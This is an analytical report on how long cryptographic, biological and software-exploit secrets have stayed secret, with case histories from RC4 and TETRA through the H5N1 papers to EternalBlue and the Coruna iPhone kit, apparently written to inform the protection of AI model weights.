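A well-designed cipher stays secure even if an opponent knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and many companies have ignored it.

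Ron Rivest designed the cipher RC4 in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which kept it a trade secret but licensed it to Microsoft, Apple and others. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted code for it to a cryptographers' mailing list, and programmers confirmed that the code matched the real cipher. According to King (1994), in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, someone had apparently broken a non-disclosure agreement. Weinstein (1997), writing from an address at the software company Netscape, insisted that somebody had worked the cipher out from a product. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (1994), in Dr. Dobb's Journal, presented both explanations as possible, and nobody seems to have settled the matter.

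The posting did not compromise existing systems, because their keys were still secret, and it reassured users that RC4 had no trapdoor. But it also let outsiders look for faults. A little over a year later, Andrew Roos reported a weakness that, according to OpenSSL Wiki's *RC4*, contributed years afterwards to the failure of an early wireless security standard.

Disclosure did more damage to the ciphers in GSM, the most widely used mobile phone system of its time. The industry created A5/1 in 1987 and later added A5/2, a deliberately weakened version for export. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno recovered both ciphers in full from an ordinary phone. Other researchers broke A5/2 immediately. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) later showed that a personal computer could find an A5/2 key in under a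 second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. Barkan, Biham and Keller also judged that a medium-sized organisation could feasibly eavesdrop on calls encrypted with A5/1. The industry published the design of the next cipher in the series.

The ciphers in TETRA, a radio system that police forces and infrastructure companies use in more than 100 countries, stayed secret for longer. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, standardised TETRA in 1995 and gave the ciphers only to approved manufacturers, who had to protect them against extraction. In January 2021 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue began trying to recover them. Its researchers obtained three of the four encryption ciphers by combining several flaws in a common Motorola radio, and contacted the Dutch authorities that December. They withheld the technical details until August 2023 so that users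 could prepare.

One of the ciphers, TEA1, nominally has an 80-bit key, but an extra step reduces it to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which ordinary hardware can try in minutes. Midnight Blue calls this a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the word and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Anyone who knew the algorithm could listen in without being noticed, so secrecy was part of the protection here. In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish the algorithms.

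| Secret | Existed from | Ended | Holding time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption (general idea) | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | Rediscovery |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | Rediscovery |
| RC4 | 1987 | September 1994 | About 7 years | Authorised recipient or recovery from a product |
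| A5/1 | 1987 | 1994 (outline), 1999 (full) | About 7 and 12 years | Unknown for the outline, then recovery from a phone |
| TETRA ciphers | 1995 or earlier | 2021, published 2023 | About 26 years | Recovery from a radio |

### Why a shipped secret has a different life

The ciphers in products stayed secret at least as long as the methods kept in offices, but their risk of leaking was higher. All three got out, whereas outsiders rediscovered the methods at GCHQ and IBM before any known leak.

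A secret is harder to protect in a device sold to the public than in a building. A thief who wants a secret from a building has to get in or recruit somebody, and risks being caught, while the holder can improve its defences every year. The owner of a phone or radio can take it apart at home and try as many times as necessary without the manufacturer knowing. The device's protection stays much as it was at the factory while the attacker's tools improve, and the manufacturer can't recall millions of copies. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes keeping a cipher secret in millions of devices as a strategy that "eventually collapses".

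How long a secret in a product survives depends mostly on when a capable person decides to try to extract it, and less on the number of copies. The formula for several independent holders would make survival almost impossible with a million radios, but the radios are nearly identical, so a method that fails on one will usually fail on the rest. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* reports that the cipher in one popular access card stayed undisclosed for 14 years, while its maker shipped over a billion units, until researchers reconstructed it from images of the chip's circuits. With TETRA, 26 years passed before a public attempt succeeded, and the work then took less than a year. A constant yearly leak rate therefore describes such secrets poorly, because their risk can stay low for decades and then jump when somebody takes an interest.

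*The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* (Verdult, 2015) surveys some twenty ciphers and protocols from phones, access cards, car keys and other products. Researchers had been able to analyse nearly all of them, so the list has the usual bias towards secrets that got out. The TETRA figure may err in the other direction and greatly overstate how long TETRA's ciphers stayed secret. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Midnight Blue, 2023) notes that many manufacturers in different countries had the specifications, and that the most capable adversaries had probably obtained them already.

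When a developer runs an AI model only on its own servers, the weights are like a secret kept inside a building. If it installs the model on customers' hardware, they become more like a cipher built into a radio. Leaked weights are also more exposed than a good cipher that has leaked, because a thief doesn't need a separate key to use them.

### Stolen and leaked source code

Software companies usually sell their programs in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read, and keep the source code secret. In 2003, the German hacker Axel Gembe broke into the network of the game company Valve and copied the source code of its unfinished game *Half-Life 2*. The code appeared online that October. Gembe later said he had shared it with someone else, who released it. Valve had promised the game for September 2003 but didn't release it until November 2004, and it still sold millions of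 copies. The theft can't explain the whole delay, because the stolen version was far from finished.

In February 2004, parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 leaked onto the internet. Traces in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a company that had licensed the code, so the leak probably came from an authorised recipient. Within days, someone read the code and published a security flaw in an old version of the Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaw in a newer version.

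The source code of Windows XP leaked in September 2020, when an anonymous user posted it on the message board 4chan. That was 19 years after the system went on sale and six years after Microsoft ended general support for it. The user wrote that hackers had been passing the files around privately for years. If so, the code stayed secret for less than 19 years. How it first leaked is unknown. Hobbyists built a partly working system from the code, but nobody has publicly traced a major attack to it.

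Lapsus$, a group made up largely of teenagers, stole code from Nvidia in February 2022 and published files from Samsung in March. The group was known for buying passwords, tricking people into revealing them and offering to pay insiders, but neither company has published a full account of how the group got in. It released Nvidia's source code, employees' login details and two certificates that the company had used to sign its software. Other criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The Samsung files included source code for Galaxy phones, and a security company found thousands of passwords and other credentials in that code. Nobody has publicly linked a large attack on Galaxy owners to the theft.

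In these cases, the best-documented misuse involved certificates stored with the code. Reading the code itself is known to have revealed one flaw, though an attacker who found others would be unlikely to have disclosed them. Competitors had little use for the programs because they couldn't legally sell them.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count or rate of source code leaks. Laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal information, so a company that loses only code may have no duty to tell anyone. The known cases therefore tend to be ones that the thieves publicised or that anybody could download, as with the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026.

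### Theft or rediscovery

Better security would have helped Valve, but it would not have stopped outsiders from rediscovering what GCHQ kept secret. It would help a holder to know whether theft or rediscovery is closer, but these holders could not tell. Ellis was unusually well placed to judge in July 1976, since he had seen Diffie and Hellman's ideas and knew the solution, yet he misjudged how near they were to it. How difficult a discovery was for a holder's own staff is a poor guide to how soon an outsider will make it. GCHQ went more than three years after Ellis's proof without a method, and then Cocks found one in a single night.

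Researchers have since measured how often different people find the same software flaw, but no comparable figure exists for whole methods of attack. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position with the cryptographic weaknesses they were withholding in December 2026.

Academics who rediscover something usually publish it, so GCHQ and the NSA learned within months that they had lost their monopoly on public-key methods. But an intelligence service that worked out differential cryptanalysis for itself in 1980 would have kept quiet, and ETSI may never find out whether a foreign service was reading TETRA traffic in 2005. The dates in the table are therefore the latest at which each monopoly can have ended, and the true dates may be years earlier.

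## Withheld biology methods since 2001

Academic biologists build their careers on publishing, so those who keep a result secret give up most of the credit for it. American policy also has no middle category between open and secret. Government-funded fundamental research should stay open unless an agency classifies it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Attempts to withhold pathogen research done in open laboratories have therefore been rare. The best-known attempts each ended within about two years because someone decided to publish the details.

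### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

In 2001 Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations, reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is not dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested that someone might make a smallpox virus that the vaccine would not stop.

Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts before publishing, and none saw a reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, also asked the government. The government had no objection because the work did not violate the treaty banning biological weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*,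 add that the government feared another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce.

Critics thought the paper should never have been published. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, points out that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks, so they were poorly placed to judge who might misuse the result. Some experts, however, credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

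After someone mailed anthrax spores to public figures in 2001, the American government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice. The first manuscripts it reviewed, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed at least 50 million people in 1918. The board quickly supported publication, asking only that the authors spell out the benefits for public health, and the virus's complete genetic sequence became public that October. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, has said he wished it had taken more time.

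In 2005, the US health department asked a journal not to print an analysis of how a toxin could contaminate the milk supply. The journal printed it anyway, arguing that open research makes the public safer.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from one person to another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. The groups used different methods, but both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

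Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Hundreds of flu specialists heard the talk, but he declined to give the exact genetic changes, as Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September* reports. He submitted a full manuscript to *Science* at about the same time. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

On 12 October eight members of the NSABB received both manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* notes that the board had never recommended such a restriction before. The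 government made the request public on 20 December, and both journals agreed to consider it. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, and later extended the pause to about a year.

About 46 people on or around the board had seen the manuscripts by late November. The authors, editors, referees and officials who handled them probably bring the total to around a hundred, but nobody seems to have published a count. Another 60 or so officials and observers attended a board meeting in March 2012, where everyone had two hours to read the revised versions.

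The plan for restricted distribution failed before anyone could test it because no system existed to carry it out. *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to every responsible scientist who needed them. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said his group had seen the need for such a system about five years earlier and had told the board, to no effect. Keim replied that working out the distribution was "not our job".

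The list of legitimate recipients was also long. Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012), in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, wanted to include the public health services of 16 countries and territories where the virus had recently infected people or animals, among them China, Iran and Israel. They added international reference laboratories, makers of vaccines, drugs and tests, and research laboratories that might otherwise create a dangerous variant by accident. They opposed redaction, so they had a reason to make the list long, but most of these recipients are hard to rule out.

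Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system quickly. Withholding the details could also have damaged a 2011 agreement under which countries share samples of flu viruses and get access to vaccines in return. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that 22 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February had unanimously agreed that the system could not be started quickly, and that most of them favoured full publication. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to take on the job.

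Officials had dropped the option of redaction before the board met again on 29 and 30 March, so members could recommend only full publication or none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority had concluded that the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. The minority drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's data. The board therefore reversed its position partly because its view of the danger had changed and partly because it had no workable alternative, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

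Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which regarded sending the paper to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. He said he was prepared to submit it without a licence, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*, but he applied under protest and received one in late April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government was entitled to require the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could require one.

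Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. The editor of *Science* had said in February that both had been expected to appear in mid-March. Against that schedule, the controversy delayed Kawaoka's paper by about seven weeks and Fouchier's by about three months, though the schedule may already have allowed for the board's first review.

No leak of the manuscripts is publicly known, but a letter about them did leak. On 12 April, Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to an NIH official and the other members to complain that the March meeting had been one-sided. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that an anonymous source passed the letter to *Nature* within four days. The letter mentioned that Fouchier had a further unpublished result, but nobody could have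 made a virus from it, so the capability did not leak. Still, a group of readers much like the one that had kept the manuscripts confidential for months failed to keep a politically interesting letter confidential for a week.

### Botulinum "type H"

In 2013, researchers reported that a botulinum toxin they had discovered was unlike the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They themselves asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed.

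Without the sequence or samples of the bacterium, however, few other groups could work on a treatment or check whether one was needed. Access to the samples was disputed, and Lewis and colleagues quote a later commentary in which Keim called it "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxin worked after all. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of known types. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, explains that researchers renamed it and that antitoxins neutralise it less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. The reason for secrecy had gone, and the sequence was public by 2015.

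The secrecy probably prolonged a false alarm. The discoverers' caution was reasonable given what they believed in 2013, but the restriction excluded the people best able to correct that belief.

### Tiered access since 2025

A team led by Microsoft has since built the kind of system that was missing in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the team found in computer simulations that AI tools could redesign toxins so that most might get past this screening. According to Microsoft, the team spent ten months working discreetly on a fix and distributing it to DNA companies. It published its findings in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

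The paper left out some data and methods. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science controls access to this material in tiers. Applicants give their identity and purpose, and those it approves sign agreements on how they will use the material.

This arrangement avoided several of the problems of 2012. The team had an organisation willing to run it before the paper came out, and no government had to create a new legal category. DNA companies needed the details most urgently, and they are a much smaller group than the world's flu laboratories and health services. It is too early to judge how well the material will stay restricted. Even a first year without a leak would be weak evidence, because a secret with a high leak rate of 0.2 a year still has an 82% chance of not leaking in its first year.

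Others want to extend tiered access to AI tools and data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a January 2026 report from NTI|bio, which proposes setting access to each biological AI tool according to its risk, and a paper in *Science* on governing biological data. Both are proposals, so there is no record yet of how long their restrictions would hold.

Government rules now mostly apply earlier, before research has produced anything to withhold. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces American policy from 2012 to a May 2024 version that requires high-level review before the government funds work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. That version does not cover privately funded research, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

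### How to count a secret that its holder releases

Thieves had little opportunity to expose these secrets. The H5N1 details were restricted for less than a year before journals published them, and the researchers had wanted to publish from the start. GCHQ's staff, by contrast, had no career reason to publish and kept quiet about public-key cryptography even after others had rediscovered it.

A release ends the holding time and does not count as a leak, but the holder-years before it are still included in the leak rate. Statisticians call such a case censored because it shows only the minimum time the secret would have lasted without the release.

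| Result | Withheld | How it ended | Entry in a leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Never | Published February 2001 | None |
| 1918 virus | Never | Published October 2005 | None |
| Kawaoka's H5N1 details | October 2011 or earlier to May 2012 | Release | At least 0.6 years, no leak |
| Fouchier's H5N1 details | September 2011 or earlier to June 2012 | Release | At least 0.8 years, no leak |
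| Botulinum "type H" sequence | 2013 to 2015 at the latest | Release | Up to 2 years, no leak |

Together the three withheld results give only about three holder-years of evidence. Even if such secrets leaked at an average rate of one per holder-year, there would be a 5% chance, exp(−3), of seeing no leak. Three holder-years without a leak therefore can't rule out a rate high enough to worry any holder.

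Censoring also causes a bias if holders tend to release secrets that were about to get out anyway, because the standard calculation assumes that a released secret was no more likely to leak than one the holder kept. The H5N1 case probably violates this assumption, since the difficulty of controlling distribution was one reason for publishing. Repeating the calculation with each doubtful release counted as a leak on the day it happened shows how much this matters and gives an upper estimate. For H5N1 that would be too pessimistic, because most board members also thought the papers less dangerous than they had first believed.

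The table omits classified government work. It also omits the cases Lewis and colleagues mention in which researchers reportedly threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. If these stories are true, the secrets may have been kept for decades, but nobody can date them. An organism's escape from a laboratory doesn't count as a leak here, because it releases a disease rather than a method.

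### Is redaction worth attempting?

Redaction reduces the number of people who can use a result. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the NSABB, disliked the idea at first but came to support it because he thought the H5N1 experiments were too easy to repeat. A published method is most useful to people who could follow it but could not have devised it. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that even an easily rediscovered result can be worth withholding if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled. Unlike publication, redaction can also be reversed later if it turns out to be unnecessary.

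Fouchier and colleagues replied that they had used only published methods, and that other virologists could do similar experiments without reading their paper. The timing supports them, since two groups reached the same general result within months of each other. But the same agency had funded both groups to look for it, so this is weaker evidence of easy rediscovery than two unconnected discoveries would be. Their argument also applies mainly to expert virologists. Someone with less tacit knowledge would have struggled even with the full paper, and more so without it.

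The redacted versions of the H5N1 papers were never published, so the affair does not prove that redaction cannot last, although people often cite it as proof. The attempt to design a worldwide distribution system in four months failed, and it began after hundreds of people had heard the main finding and dozens had read the details. The publicity was also harmful. Lewis and colleagues warn that potential misusers learn which approaches experts consider dangerous when people argue publicly over whether to suppress a result.

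Permanent redaction looks unrealistic for a result that many laboratories need and several could reproduce. A delay is easier to achieve, and its value depends on what the holder does in the meantime. The Microsoft-led team used its ten months to get a fix to the companies that needed it. Most of the H5N1 delay was spent deciding whether to publish, and in the botulinum case secrecy delayed the tests that showed a treatment already existed.

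## Leaks from government and commercial exploit stockpiles, 2013 to 2026

A stolen software exploit is the closest past equivalent of a stolen AI model, because both are files that work as soon as someone copies them. Intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them keep stockpiles of exploits. Parts of several stockpiles have leaked since 2013, and some holders took years to find out.

The most valuable exploits use a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker has not fixed, usually because it does not know about it. Even people who install every update are unprotected. Agencies use these exploits to spy on foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. If the maker fixes the flaw, the exploit stops working. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) describes this as "a window closing on a legitimate target".

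Keeping a flaw secret also leaves the agency's own country exposed to anyone else who finds it. American agencies weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a joint review that decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw. They disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, 10 of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government does not reveal how many it keeps secret.

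### Hacking Team, 2015

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies, along with exploits for installing it. On 5 July 2015 an intruder using the name Phineas Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and used it to publish about 400 gigabytes of internal files, including emails, source code and working exploits. The intruder, who had broken into a rival spyware company the year before, later claimed to have got in through a previously unknown flaw in a device on Hacking Team's network.

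Some of the exploits used flaws unknown to Adobe in its Flash Player, a program then installed on most personal computers. Within about two days, criminals had added one of these exploits to the kits they use to infect visitors to websites. Chinese espionage groups were also using it within days. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, three days after the leak, but people remained exposed until they installed it.

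It is hard to say how long Hacking Team had kept these secrets. The emails show that it had bought exploits from freelance developers, sometimes on terms that let the developer sell the same exploit to others, so the company was never the only holder of those exploits.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue, 2016–17

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of NSA tools for breaking into firewalls and offered to auction more. The newest files in the set dated from 2013, so someone may have copied them about three years before the agency's loss became public. No bid came close to the group's asking price. On 14 April 2017 the group published NSA tools for breaking into Windows computers for free, including an exploit called EternalBlue.

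The NSA had kept EternalBlue secret for about five years, according to SC Magazine, which relied on interviews in the *Washington Post*. Some staff thought it so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft. Former employees quoted by Pulse Uganda recalled that the agency never seriously considered doing so. Both accounts could be true if the staff who objected had little influence. The secret may have held for less than five years, because the thief may have had the exploit well before its publication.

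International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the theft but did not warn the public. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Many organisations had still not installed the fix by May. Some of them still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and for which it at first offered no free fix.

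WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them, began spreading on 12 May, four weeks after the publication. It used EternalBlue to move between computers without any action by users, and infected more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. A security researcher halted most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the government later put the health service's costs at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from about $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

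NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it first spread through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. It soon reached international companies, including the shipping line Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Not all of that is due to the leak. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to reach others, including some that had Microsoft's fix. It could probably have caused a good deal of damage without the NSA's exploits, though nobody can say how much. The leak's contribution to later attacks is also hard to measure. Pulse Uganda reported that experts believed EternalBlue had made a 2019 ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore far worse, but a Maryland congressman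 said after an NSA briefing that there was no evidence it was used.

How the tools left the NSA remains unknown. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators suspected an employee or contractor had carelessly left some of them on a remote computer about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them there. According to Reuters, the NSA learned of the mistake soon afterwards and watched for signs that someone else was using the tools, but did not tell the makers of the affected products. Task & Purpose mentions reports connecting the loss to Harold Martin, a contractor who admitted taking classified material home over more than 20 years. Prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone.

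### Vault 7, 2016–17

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. The first batch contained more than 8,000 documents and files. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, and no epidemic comparable to WannaCry followed. The documents were still useful to people who could read them closely. Cisco, which makes network equipment, found a flaw in them that affected more than 300 models of its switches.

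The source was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had written some of the tools. He had quarrelled with a colleague and his managers, and the agency had revoked some of his access. According to prosecutors, he regained access on 20 April 2016, copied the unit's backup files and sent them to WikiLeaks within weeks. A first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

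A CIA task force examined the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that users could access old data indefinitely. Investigators could not establish how much Schulte had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

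The unit's system did not monitor its users, so the CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force concluded that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

### Leaks that nobody announced

The theft of an exploit can go unnoticed, because the thief copies it and leaves the original in place, and may have no reason to tell anyone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, likened the leaks of government exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles (reported in Fortune, 2017), which a navy could detect by counting its stock.

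Security companies later uncovered two unpublicised losses of this kind. In May 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used versions of NSA-linked tools since March 2016. That was five months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared and more than a year before they published the Windows tools. Buckeye had attacked organisations in Hong Kong, Belgium and several other places. Its versions differed from the published ones, and it did not seem to have the rest of the collection, which suggested that it had not received the same files. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely captured traces of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from them, though it could not rule out a theft.

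Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a similar case in February 2021. In 2014, another Chinese group, APT31, copied a Windows exploit that the NSA's hackers had held since about 2013. APT31 used its copy from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, so the group may have used the exploit against an American target. Check Point suggested that APT31 had captured the NSA's version during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, found it on a third party's network that both sides had entered, or taken it from the NSA's own attack servers.

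An exploit is easy for a target to copy because its owner has to send it to the target's computer, whereas people can use an AI model without receiving its weights. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned after WannaCry that a target who recorded the network traffic could copy the exploit and replace the part that determines what the attack does. Some people at the NSA had worried about this too. A former official quoted by International Business Times UK feared that a target might discover EternalBlue and use it against the US military.

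Defenders sometimes capture an exploit by luck. Kaspersky's *Coruna* recounts how the Russian security company found a sophisticated attack on iPhones in 2023 because it was monitoring its own office Wi-Fi. The company investigated for more than six months and published what it learned about the flaws. Other researchers then wrote exploits for those flaws without seeing the attackers' code.

Symantec and Check Point recognised the copies by comparing them with the originals, which the Shadow Brokers had published. Without that unrelated leak, the tools would probably have looked like Buckeye's and APT31's own work. Buckeye's first known use went unreported for about three years and APT31's copy for about seven, so any count of known leaks is a minimum.

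These findings also complicate an argument for keeping flaws secret. Clary quotes two security experts, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who saw "no clear evidence" in Russian and Chinese attacks that those countries had the same zero-days as the United States. By then, two Chinese groups had some of the same exploits, which they had apparently copied. The RAND study Clary was reviewing examined how often outsiders independently discover such flaws and did not cover stolen tools.

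### The Trenchant sales, 2022–25

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits and sells them only to the US government and close allies. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) describes the career of the executive who stole from Trenchant. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, then joined one of the two small companies that became Trenchant.

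In April 2022 Williams, using the name John Taylor, wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that supplies exploits to customers including the Russian government. The broker agreed to pay about $240,000 for a first exploit. Over the next three years he sold it eight exploits or parts of exploits in all, under contracts for more than $4 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, and that Williams, who had access to the network, copied the files to a portable drive.

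Trenchant learned in October 2024, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. Williams became general manager the same month, and the company gave him oversight of the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no intrusion, but it found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant dismissed another employee on suspicion of leaking exploits, which he denied doing. In June 2025, shortly before the FBI interviewed him about the theft, Williams agreed to another sale, worth $500,000. He confessed in August when agents confronted him with the evidence.

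Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted causing his employer a $35 million loss, but the court later ordered restitution of $10 million, on top of $1.3 million it had already ordered, Zero Day reported.

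Trenchant's isolated network was a serious precaution and may well have kept outsiders out, but it did not stop Williams, a trusted executive. His first theft went unnoticed for two and a half years, and the company then learned of it because a stolen tool had turned up for sale. If the buyer had kept the exploits private, Williams might never have been caught.

The US Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold some of the exploits to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen to sell the ones he thought least likely to cause harm. Neither side publicly identified an attack that used the exploits.

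### Coruna, 2025–26

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 exploits that could take over an iPhone when its owner visited a web page. Google had observed three users of the kit, which its developers apparently called Coruna, during 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer used it against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency from any visitor with a vulnerable phone.

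The criminals replaced the original spyware with a program that looked for the passwords to digital wallets. Some of its comments looked to Google as if an AI language model had written them. The group also carelessly put a test version of the kit online, which revealed the developers' internal names for the exploits. The group evidently did not need the developers' skill to use the kit.

By 2025 Apple had fixed the flaws, so Coruna worked only on phones that their owners had not updated. The mobile security company iVerify estimated that the attack had still affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack*.

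Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote Coruna's most deeply penetrating exploits and those used in the attack it found on its own iPhones in 2023. One Coruna exploit is an updated version of the earlier code, and the others share its framework. This is strong evidence against rediscovery, because someone working only from the published descriptions would not have reproduced the attackers' code. The shared code does not show which country it came from. The Russian government had blamed the 2023 attack on the United States, and the NSA declined to comment.

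iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further, judging that the United States very likely built the kit and that someone leaked or stole it and resold it. The company pointed to the quality of the code and to comments in native English that resembled the inside jokes of American defence programmers. Comments are weak evidence, since anyone can write them. Two former L3Harris employees gave more direct testimony. They told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, as Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relates.

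If they are right, Williams is an obvious suspect for the leak. The dates fit, since the newest phones and software that Coruna recognises are from late 2023, in the middle of his sales. But the public court records do not identify the products he sold, no government has confirmed that it owned the kit, and Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread. The kit is probably American, but its link to Williams is only plausible.

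Coruna was still in mass use in November 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced more than 480 advertising domains to one criminal operation that used Coruna and similar kits against people in over 47 countries. Researchers disclosed one of the other kits, DarkSword, in March 2026. Within a week, a newer version appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing website, making the kit available to almost anyone, according to *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026).

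### Holders with no known loss

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of working exploits from Britain's GCHQ, Israel's Unit 8200 or the Australian Signals Directorate, though all three probably hold many. The Russian and Chinese intelligence services have no publicly known loss on the NSA's scale. Files from the Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon appeared online in February 2024, but they were mainly documents and chat messages. The American exploit buyer Zerodium has no known loss.

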